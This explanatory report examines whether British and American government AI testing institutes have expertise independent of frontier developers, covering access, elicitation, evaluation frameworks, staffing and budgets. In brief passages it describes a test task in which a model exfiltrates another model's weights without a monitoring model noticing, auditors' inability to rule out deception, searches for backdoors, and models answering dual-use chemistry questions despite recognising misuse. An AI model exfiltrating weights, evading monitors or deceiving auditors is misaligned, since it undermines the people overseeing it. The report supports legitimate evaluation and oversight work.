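# Have government AI safety institutes built expertise independent of frontier developers?

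## What the institutes are and how they test AI models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their possible dangers. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and about ten other governments, including France and Japan, have since followed. The institutes deal mainly with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies already test their own models and publish results in a system card, a document released with the model. Governments run their own tests to get a second opinion. Whether they get one depends on how much their testers know that the developer did not tell them, and on how much more they could find out if the developer stopped helping.

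### Founding, names and missions

The British institute opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute says its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before their release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and conducts and funds research on ways to reduce the risks.

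The AI Security Institute has kept a broader remit than its name suggests. *Our Research Agenda* covers cyberattacks, scientific skills that could be used to make weapons as well as to treat patients, and ordinary crime. It also covers AI systems that escape human control, AI that manipulates people, and the strain that widespread AI could put on the economy and society.

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, according to the unsigned wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department. The trade outlet MeriTalk traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and says its original mission was to lead American work on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. On 3 June 2025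 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been used to justify censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and global competitiveness. The task list accompanying the new name partly supports him. It made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government and made it responsible for guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. But CAISI also kept the job of evaluating dangerous abilities, including those related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and was assigned to assess foreign models, including by searching for hidden backdoors. These duties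 give CAISI an incentive to stay on good terms with American developers but none to be lenient with Chinese ones.

The centre's third name came with a change of vocabulary across the federal government. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order covers agencies' websites, letters, reports and policy documents, but not statutory documents. The order gives the new term the same meaning that federal law already gives to artificial intelligence. NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a modification date of 30 September. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the centre's new name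 by 12 October, so the centre was renamed within about two weeks of the order, which probably caused the change.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists duties that match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". "CAISI" therefore works well enough as a label for the body under any of its names.

Reuters, relaying a report by the news site The Information, wrote that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would work under Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could lead to further changes at the centre and would bring it closer to politicians, though not in itself to developers.

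### One test, from agreement to publication

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before the public can use it. For example, before a developer releases a new model, UK AISI might test how much the model would help someone break into computer networks.

Testing begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. CAISI's task list includes voluntary agreements, and the American body signed its first ones, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. UK AISI also tests by arrangement with the companies. Both institutes depend completely on developers for access, because neither can compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that only new legislation would change that. In the autumn of 2026, UK AISI's early access lapsed for 17 days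 after the White House asked developers to hold new models back.

The institutes depend on developers nearly as much for access. The model runs on the developer's computers, and the testers reach it through a connection that the developer opens and can close. The developer chooses the version, the number of days and queries, and whether the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests are on or off. Three days with an unfinished version allow a much weaker test than a month with the final one. Developers have less control over testing of open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone with enough computers can run them. CAISI has assessed several of these, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, but by then the public had the model too.

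The institute mostly designs its own tests, and its staff can do this without the developer. With Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other partners, they first work out which attacks would do serious harm and which skills a model would need to make them possible. They then write evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do) for each skill, ranging from easy to human-expert level. By the time of the research agenda, they had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations. They took the same approach to the danger of AI systems copying themselves across the internet, breaking that ability into smaller ones and building 50 tasks to cover them. In one task, the model has to smuggle out another model's parameters while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

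An institute may need outside help to build its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how CAISI obtained DualChem, a test on chemistry that could serve good or bad ends. The government chose the subject, but much of the skilled work fell to Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, which assembled the 600 questions and ran about 30 models on them. The best models got roughly two thirds of the questions right, and most models went on answering even where they had recognised the possible misuse. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn widely circulated tests, which inflates their scores. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, gave that as the reason governments need their own tests.

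Then the testers have to get the model to show its full ability, a step called elicitation, by using prompts, tools or further training. Automated evaluations are quick, but UK AISI's staff concede that they often miss what a skilled attacker could get out of a model. To find the upper limit, the institute has cyber and AI specialists work together to push the model as far as it will go and track how little human help it needs to finish a task. A low score can mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not find a way to make it do so. The developer has worked with the model for months and knows which settings and tools suit it, and nobody can train a closed model further without the developer's permission. The institute therefore depends partly on the developer at this step, and any error from weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

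Institutes also do most of their own scoring. Some cyber tasks can be scored automatically, because the model either breaks in or does not. Free-text answers need a judge. When UK AISI tested whether models would help with crimes such as embezzlement, it had a language model sort the replies into refusals, insubstantial answers and substantial ones. Its staff acknowledge that the test used only text, took one reply per question and measured only willingness to answer. A grading model also makes errors of its own, and it may well come from one of the developers. Scores are hard to interpret on their own, so UK AISI plans to compare models' results with those of people doing the same tasks.

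Before a model is released, institute staff privately tell the developer which of the model's abilities worry them and where its safeguards are weak. In the work on crime, for example, they point out kinds of request that the model should have learned to refuse. Officials elsewhere in government also receive the findings. The developer decides what to fix.

The last step is publication, which does not always happen. Results may appear in the developer's system card, where the developer chooses how to describe the outside test, or in the institute's own report. NIST, for example, lists a joint pre-deployment test with UK AISI among CAISI's publications. An agreement with a company can limit what the institute reports, and so can the institute's own caution. UK AISI's staff write that they cannot publish their methods in full because their work is sensitive. Readers therefore cannot tell from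 a two-line account whether it describes weeks of careful testing or a single afternoon of it.

### The argument from what developers know

Developers know far more about their models than governments do, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. Opponents of regulation can argue from this that developers should define safe practice themselves and that governments should at most hold them to their promises. Their reasoning would be that nobody can write sensible safety rules for a technology without knowing what it does and how it fails. The developer has chosen the training data, watched the model through months of training, and tested versions that no outsider will ever see, while officials see the model late, briefly and by invitation.

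The conclusion does not follow even if all the premises are true. A drug regulator knows less about a new compound than its manufacturer does, so the law requires the manufacturer to hand over its trial data. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has the legal power to require the same of AI developers. The argument is stronger where access is voluntary, because the developer knows the most about its model and also decides who else can learn about it.

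An institute with its own knowledge challenges the premises. It does not have to match the developer on everything, because much of the knowledge a safety rule needs lies outside the company, such as where an untrained person gets stuck when trying to make a toxin or how a hostile state would get into a power grid. Governments hold a good deal of this knowledge, some of it secret, and UK AISI draws on it through the cyber security centre, the Home Office and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Fenkell similarly told FedScoop that in CAISI's work with Scale, the company knew how to build tests and the government knew the risks. If that is right, each side knows things the other does not, and a good test needs knowledge from both.

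The AI Security Institute counts among its assets close work with companies that gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Its staff gain real knowledge this way, but developers can withhold it, and an institute that knew only what developers shared would support the claim that developers know best. CAISI has started to write down good practice itself, and until 22 February 2027 it is taking comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives a person beyond what that person could already do. But its job is to help industry develop voluntary standards, so even a very well-informed CAISI would mostly be giving advice.

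### Repeating, checking and finding

How much a government test weakens the argument depends on what the test adds to the developer's own result. For example, a developer might report in a system card that its new model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks.

If the institute's testers ran the same tasks and also got 40%, that would show that they can run a model competently and that the company reported its figure honestly. Both are worth knowing, but the testers would learn almost nothing new about the model. If the tasks had leaked into the training data, both figures would be too high by the same amount.

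The institutes could instead check the claim by another method, writing their own hacking tasks, bringing in their own experts, and seeing whether the model performs at about the level the developer claimed. Agreement would then be stronger evidence, because a leak or grading mistake in the company's tasks would be unlikely to recur in the institute's. Disagreement is also informative, but somebody has to work out which test went wrong, and a lower score from the institute may only mean that it was worse at eliciting the model's abilities.

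Institutes could also find something new, such as a way round the safeguards or an ability that the developer had not thought to test for. Such a finding would do the most to weaken the claim that only developers understand their models, but it is also the hardest to recognise from outside. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests, citing its parent department's annual report. Readers cannot tell from that count how many of the weaknesses the developers already knew about, or how many the testers found only because a developer gave them more access than ordinary customers get. A discovery that depended on such access is new knowledge, but the institute could not have reached it alone.

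## How to judge whether a government tester has expertise of its own

AI evaluation does not yet have agreed criteria for certifying testers, or organizations to apply them (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). A forensic laboratory can show how its staff scored on proficiency tests, but anyone who wants to know how well a government institute understands the AI models it tests has to infer it from hiring records, published tests and the mistakes the institute has caught.

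Two recent frameworks help with part of this judgment. AEF-1 is a standard for a single outside test, and PAAI is a way to describe who controls the things a test depends on. Neither measures skill, so judging expertise requires separate indicators.

### AEF-1 and the conditions for one independent test

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, published AEF-1 in late 2025. The standard's first author, Conrad Stosz, is a former acting director of CAISI, according to the forum's launch notice, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also contributed, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Someone who had run a government institute therefore helped write the standard, though the organisations behind it are mostly private.

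Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, describe its four conditions:

- Access: testers can put any question they like to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
- Resources: testers have enough computing power to run a test, study the result and try again, and enough time to be thorough.
- Analytic autonomy: testers decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the findings.
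- Openness about method: testers publish enough for a reader to judge the work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds detail on the last two. Autonomy means the testers define the metrics, work out how to bring a behaviour out of the model and decide what counts as success, instead of confirming an approach the company has already picked. Openness means disclosing who the tester is, the scope of the test, the limits on access and any restriction on publication.

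AEF-1 also bars payment that depends on the result and requires testers to disclose financial dependence on the developer. It says people who own shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the evaluation. The payment rule hardly matters to government institutes, because taxpayers fund them, but the rule on shares matters to an institute that recruits from AI companies.

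Suppose a developer gives a government team two weeks of unrestricted queries to a finished model and lets the team choose every test, but then rewrites the team's account of the results for its own system card. This arrangement still fails on autonomy, because autonomy includes control over how the findings are presented.

The standard covers working conditions, which limits its use for judging expertise. A team of novices could meet it with a month of full access, while the best cyber testers could not if they had only two days. It also applies to one engagement at a time, so an institute that passed in March may have no access in June. Adan and colleagues note that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator who already has enough access to be worth assessing. They add that most of the organisations that drafted such standards had the infrastructure to meet them.

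### PAAI and control over a test

Adan and colleagues built PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) to study who controls AI evaluation, first in twelve African projects and then in joint tests between national institutes.

Power over a test has two parts. Design authority is control over what the test covers and how it is scored. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access the test needs. Design authority has two levels. An organisation with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm, which metrics and automatic scorers to use, and how to analyse the results. An organisation with content authority only supplies tasks, data or languages within those rules. For example, an institute has content authority if it writes forty phishing tasks for a test whose grader and pass mark somebody else chose, though the final report's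 acknowledgements probably won't make that clear.

Under the paper's rule for infrastructure, evaluators hold the authority if they control the resources for the funded period and the provider cannot take them back at will. A foundation grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, and free cloud credits from a technology company count as partly the evaluator's.

Access covers who may use a model, for how long, with what right of renewal, and whether the evaluator runs the model or only works on output that others produced. Adequacy means that the test is rigorous and suits the setting it is supposed to describe. Independence means choosing a target without a provider's approval, publishing without restriction, continuing the work from one model release to the next, and attacking a model hard without risking future access. Co-authorship is recorded separately, because a name on a paper does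 not show that the person's institution could have done the work.

The two kinds of authority can combine in four ways. In *extractive collaboration*, the participant has neither. Hospitals in five African countries collected ultrasound scans for a University of Barcelona study, and ten of the people involved became co-authors, but they had no documented part in the design or analysis. The study ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so the need for expensive hardware did not keep them out.

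In *dependent innovation*, the participant designs the test but cannot run or sustain it alone. Masakhane, an African research community, designed Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, and tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' commercial interfaces. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors.

An organisation with *constrained independence* has both kinds of authority but too few resources to grow. For example, South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets, on their own computers and paid cloud services, and volunteers did much of the labelling. In the last configuration, *execution without design*, an organisation runs tests that others designed. This appeared only in the joint tests between institutes.

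Among the African projects, design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. The paper acknowledges that this is partly true by definition, because its definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. It also relies on public documents about a small number of cases. PAAI is therefore more useful here for its vocabulary than as evidence of how governments fare.

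Government institutes are hard to place in this scheme because a rich state can own most of the infrastructure and still not have the model. Under the scheme, an institute's budget and computers count as its own, but access that a developer can cut off does not. The same team could therefore be classed as constrained independence when it tests a downloaded open-weight model and as dependent innovation when it tests an unreleased American one. It makes more sense to classify each test than each institute.

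Contractors also make a government tester's own expertise harder to judge. Scale AI said that under its agreement with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, the government would create benchmarks and independent companies would run the tests. Developers could then choose whether to share their results with the government. Scale argues that this spares the state a costly testing operation of its own. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, though the saving is probably real. But officials who write tests and never run them learn little about how models behave under pressure, and some results may never reach them. The government did even less for DualChem, the chemistry test, because Scale also wrote the questions.

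### Independent in what, and from whom

Independence can mean four things, and an institute can have any of them without the others. An institute has *technical independence* if it can choose, build, run and interpret a test using its own knowledge. It has *access independence* if it has access to the model that the developer cannot withdraw. It has *publication independence* if it can report its findings, including bad news, without anyone's consent. It has *political independence* if ministers and officials cannot steer what it studies or concludes.

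Deep access can come with very little independence. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing outside evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like" privileges. These evaluators would see much more than testers who send queries from outside, but disputes over what they may publish had already begun. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the security terms that could apply, including company-managed devices, activity logs and rules for storing or deleting evaluators' notes. If the company keeps the notes, evaluators leave with only what they remember. The paper also warns that too much developer control over access, notes or records could undermine evaluators' independence.

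Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) places evaluations on a spectrum by how independent they are of the model's provider, and distinguishes contracted "second-party" evaluators from third-party researchers. A government institute that tests under a signed agreement gets access much as a contracted evaluator does but, like a third-party researcher, is not paid by the company.

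All outside testers are also limited in what they can currently do. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, and in January 2026 they treated the first as the peak of existing practice. It would be unfair to mark a government institute down for missing a determined lie that no private auditor could have detected either.

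An institute could be independent of every company and still have a minister decide what it examines. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses UK AISI, which ministers set up without legislation and whose mandate shifted twice in 15 months, dropping bias and discrimination. UK AISI's remit is still broad, so the narrowing may have been less severe than Rost suggests, but the decision was political rather than technical. Rost treats voluntary access as a separate weakness, and points out that when a company refuses access, nobody is obliged to tell Parliament or the public.

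Political control of an institute is a poor guide to how much its staff know. A cyber team keeps its skills even if a minister stops it from publishing. Political control changes which questions the institute studies and which answers the public hears. Reducing an institute's dependence on developers can also increase its dependence on government. For example, a law compelling developers to hand over models would free an institute from relying on their goodwill, but might also bring it under closer government direction.

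Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations under public supervision, partly so that no single institution holds all the power over AI oversight. They also argue that most governments persistently struggle to build and keep enough expertise. Several of them work for organisations that would do the auditing, which is a reason for some caution, though the difficulty they describe is familiar in government.

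### Signs of expertise

The frameworks describe a tester's position. The indicators in this table concern the tester's ability, and each can mislead.

| Indicator | Counts for expertise | Counts against it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who could do the developer's test | People who have built or run comparable tests | Contractors do the skilled work and nobody can check it | A large staff may only run other people's tests |
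| Own test sets | The institute wrote them, keeps them private and can replace them | Tasks and scoring come from the developer | A private test may be a bad one |
| Results that differ from the developer's | The gap survives a comparison of settings | Same tasks, same settings, same figure | Weak elicitation or chance can produce a gap |
| Errors found in the developer's work | The developer corrects a figure or a safeguard | Outsiders keep finding errors the institute missed | Confidential finds stay invisible |
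| Tests completed without help | Hard tests on models obtained without the developer | The developer supplies the settings or tools | Easy tests need the least help |
| Findings that others reproduce | A separate team gets the same result with its own tools | Teams with equal access cannot get it | Shared tools repeat shared mistakes |

Staff numbers are the easiest of these to obtain and perhaps the least informative. An institute can use contractors and still have expertise of its own. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to subcontract because audits require a range of skills, as long as one lead auditor is responsible for the whole audit. It matters more whether anyone at the institute could assess a contractor's work and reject it. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like those used in forensics, hidden among routine cases so that evaluators do not know which ones are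 tests. These would measure ability directly, but without them the best evidence is what the evaluators have built before.

An institute's own test set means little if the developer can read it. When an institute sends its questions to a model on a company's servers, the company may be able to log them, and a later model could be trained on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for the evaluators, nobody can fully trust their independence or their results. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the tester's consent. They also suggest planting marked data that would later show whether a model had trained on it. Technology may eventually reduce the need for such promises. UK AISI, Anthropic and the group OpenMined have tested an arrangement based on secure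 enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that protect both sides' secrets, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

Secrecy creates a problem because an institute that never shows its tasks to outsiders has to check alone whether they measure what it claims. Kalkar and colleagues stress that a skilled evaluator can apply a method perfectly and still learn nothing if the method does not support the claim. When the US nuclear regulator reviews computer models of reactor accidents, it considers how their predictions compare with experimental data. An institute's own test of hacking skill should be checked in the same way, for instance by seeing whether people who do well on it are also good at breaking into real networks.

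Readers need to check whether chance could explain a difference between an institute's results and the developer's before interpreting it. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 40% of 50 hacking tasks, and an institute finds 30% on 50 comparable tasks of its own. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 9.5 percentage points, so the ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks on each side, the standard error falls to about two points, and the same gap would need another explanation.

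The direction of the gap between an institute's score and the developer's also matters, because a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. If the institute's score is higher, and its grader is sound and the answers have not leaked, its staff have probably drawn out something the developer's staff missed. An institute may also have political reasons for wanting a foreign model to score badly, so its low score for a rival country's model deserves as much scepticism as a company's high score for its own.

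Agreement between an institute's result and a developer's is just as ambiguous. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, lists both confirming a developer's claims and adding "robust methodological independence" among the uses of outside assessment, and a published figure seldom shows which took place. A match is more likely to be a real check, rather than a copy, if the institute wrote down its own tasks, metrics and success criteria before it saw the company's result. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, which scientists call pre-registration, for audits.

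Errors found in a developer's work are the best evidence on the list, because the institute caught something the company missed despite its advantages. For example, staff reading a model's answers might notice that the company's automatic grader had marked correct solutions as failures, which made the model look safer than it was. But such finds often stay private. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a chance to correct factual errors in an auditor's draft, and if an institute likewise lets a company fix its own errors quietly, the public may never learn of them. A developer might also thank a government team for a trivial find, since doing so takes little effort. A changed figure or a repaired safeguard is therefore stronger evidence than thanks, and a lack of published corrections is only weak evidence that an institute lacks expertise.

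Completing a test without the developer's help is weak evidence of independent expertise, because it is common. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators have only the access that ordinary users get. Anyone with an account can send a model a list of questions, although a company's terms of service may forbid probing it more deeply. The difficulty of the work is better evidence. Downloading an open-weight model, training it further to remove its safeguards and then measuring what it can do takes more skill than running a public benchmark on the same model, which can be done in an afternoon.

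Reproducing a test depends on openness, which institutes have good reasons to limit. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends being as open as possible by default, so that readers can judge a test's quality and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible, but makes an exception for what the institute calls selective disclosure. In its summary of the argument, UK AISI says evaluators may withhold data on weapons and cyberattacks and details of successful attacks on safeguards. A tester could keep all of that secret and still publish the model version, the number of days of testing, the access it had and who chose the tasks, so the danger of the subject matter does not explain leaving these out.

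Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor with equivalent access repeat secret tests. That would be a good check, but the second auditor should use different software, because a bug in a shared tool would cause the same error in both tests. The repeat also has to happen soon, because a finding applies to one version of a model, and outsiders may be unable to retest that version once the company replaces it.

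### Does hiring from industry supply expertise or weaken it?

The people who know best how to get the most out of a frontier model tend to work for the companies that train such models. An institute that hires them gains knowledge that a developer can't cut off the way it can cut off access to its servers. That knowledge counts as the institute's own, even though a company paid for it, because the institute now relies on its staff rather than the company. Former employees may still owe their old firm a duty of confidentiality, which would limit what they can share.

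The case against such hiring is more about shared blind spots than competence. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and warned of a "monoculture" in thinking about risk. If a company never thought to test for some danger, a tester it trained may not think of it either, which would leave the institute best at the checks the developer already does well.

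Financial conflicts of interest are a more obvious worry and easier to manage. Many specialists own shares in AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues note that people who leave a private company may struggle to sell theirs quickly. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs. They also favour cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction, since a tester who hopes to work for a company has a reason to be lenient with it. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work on one narrow technical task under someone else's supervision.

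Rotating evaluators is another safeguard. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, it can reduce familiarity bias and the risk that evaluators come to identify with the company. The drawback is that a person who has spent two years testing one company's models will notice changes that a newcomer would miss.

The value of hiring from industry depends on which knowledge an institute lacks. Industry recruits are most useful for running models and eliciting their abilities, but they have no special advantage in understanding the threats themselves, which people from the police, the security services and university laboratories may well know better. An institute that fills its technical posts from industry and draws its test designers from several professions gets most of the benefit of industry experience and avoids much of the monoculture, which is probably not true if its test designers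 all come from two companies.

Industry knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left a developer in 2024 knows how models were trained in 2024. The expertise belongs to the institute only if recruits pass on what they know and colleagues keep it current. One way to check is to see whether the institute can repeat its hardest test after the person who designed it has left. If the work stops, the knowledge belonged to that one employee.

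## Staff, pay and recruitment from AI companies

Institutes and developers compete for the same few specialists, and an institute's payroll and budget show how well it can compete.

### Staff and money in Britain

In June 2026 the British government advertised for a new director of UK AISI. According to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, the director helps to run about 200 people, over 100 of them technical. The 2026 annual report of DSIT, the institute's parent department, also puts the technical staff at over 100 for the year to March 2026. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May, probably counting only technical staff.

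These figures give little information about the institute's growth, because DSIT writes that it has "grown to" this size without giving its earlier size. "Over 100" could mean 105 or 160, and none of these documents contains a definition of technical staff.

The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. It also lists priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion, which seems to be in addition to that funding. DSIT's budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30 includes £240 million for the institute, an average of £60 million a year. If the two funding figures cover the same things, the institute's average annual funding would be about 9% lower in cash terms, and lower still after inflation.

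Recruitment may already reflect this. The AI Security Institute's advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) invited applications until the end of August. By late November its *Careers* page listed no technical roles, only a workplace IT job, though the technical posts may have been filled. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to take on new work but warn it not to overstretch its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

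In mid-2026 most of the institute's senior leaders came from AI companies, universities or intelligence agencies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was a technology investor.

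By the end of November, at least three of those five no longer held these posts. Leung gave up her full-time job at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The careers page now describes Irving as the former chief scientist. Others now hold Beaumont's interim post. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors.

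### What a British offer is worth

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, gives the pay scale for technical staff. Each salary combines a civil service base with a "technical allowance" that brings it closer to market pay. The last column shows the advertised pension rate applied to the base.

| Level | Base | Allowance | Salary | Employer's pension contribution |
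|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

A recruit at the bottom of Level 3 earns £65,000, made up of a £39,850 base and a £25,150 allowance. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base, but none of the allowance, into a pension. That adds £11,545, for a package of about £76,500. If the contribution were also paid on the allowance, it would be £18,831, about £7,300 a year more. At Level 7, where the allowance is almost half the salary, the difference is about £20,400.

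The allowance lets the institute pay specialists well above the civil service scale without changing the scale. With it, a senior researcher can earn more than the director, whose salary range is £100,000 to £162,500.

The salaries are still low by industry standards. Public comparisons mostly use American pay, which probably overstates the gap in London. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, cites a median of over $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry, based on data from the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi. At the exchange rate the New York Times used in May, that is around £370,000, or two and a half times the top of the British scale. The figure may include company shares, which can lose their value. The gap is much wider for the most sought-after researchers. According to the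 New York Times, many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies.

Salaries can't account for most of the institute's £66 million budget. Even if all 200 staff earned £145,000, pay and pension contributions would come to about £33 million before payroll taxes, or half the budget, and the true figure must be a good deal lower. The rest presumably pays for computing, outside specialists, grants and buildings. The institute could therefore double its budget without hiring many more experts, and a cut might reduce computing before it led to job losses.

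### Hiring without open competition

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces that rule, that it could not recruit the people it wanted this way. Top AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). DSIT argued that the institute had to start work quickly and that the skills did not exist elsewhere in government.

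The law allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. Departments usually request each senior exception separately, but the Commission piloted "class approvals" with the institute. These let a department make several appointments within agreed conditions, and are granted before it knows whom it will appoint. The conditions covered the type of role and how the institute assessed candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews. The institute also had to report on its appointments. After the pilot, the Commission raised DSIT's allowance and extended the method to other organisations.

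Candidates recruited without open competition were still assessed. Those applying for technical jobs now take one or two skills tests, such as a take-home coding task, and have between two and four interviews. This is probably a better filter for elicitation skills than a standard civil service application. However, the glowing accounts of the scheme come from the Commission and Leung, who both helped design it, and neither compares the people it recruited with those an open competition would have found.

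The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 33 people, in a senior grade or on an equivalent salary, whom departments reported between April and October 2025. Fifteen of them are at UK AISI, all on temporary 24-month appointments. The other 18, most of them lawyers on loan to the competition regulator, are on secondment, which usually means that their old employer still employs them. At this level, then, the institute was hiring people directly, and nobody on the list was on loan from an AI developer.

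The list leaves out junior staff, people whose names the government withheld and anyone who never took up the post. It gives job titles but not previous employers, so it can't be used to count recruits from frontier developers. Secondments may be more common among junior staff, since the institute's adverts mention different benefits for secondees and, on the careers page, for consultants.

Foreign recruits may also be unable to get security clearance when they arrive. The institute can hire almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor a visa, but the two lower levels of security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Some roles need no vetting, but a researcher who moves from San Francisco on a 24-month appointment could finish it without clearance to read the classified threat assessments that give a government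 institute an advantage over a company.

### The American budget, and why Britain's is six or eight times larger

CAISI received up to $10 million from Congress in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). It also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. IFP, a Washington think tank campaigning for a bigger CAISI, spreads the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which brings its figure for 2026 funding to about $15 million. The Fund made the loan before CAISI got its current mission, for a narrower purpose that included building evaluation tools and testing models.

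Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. At the New York Times' exchange rate, UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million. Excluding the loan from CAISI's total raises the ratio to 8.8. Also using DSIT's four-year average of £60 million, about $80 million, for UK AISI gives a ratio of eight, so "six times" and "eight times" are both defensible. The New York Times compared £360 million of British government backing with the $10 million CAISI would get that year, a ratio of 48, but £360 million is more than five years of British funding at the current rate.

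| CAISI funding per year | Status | UK AISI's £66 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 8.8 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 5.9 |
| $20 million | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 | 4.4 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 3.3 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs | 1.0 |
| $100 million | Amount H.R. 9363's sponsor favours | 0.9 |

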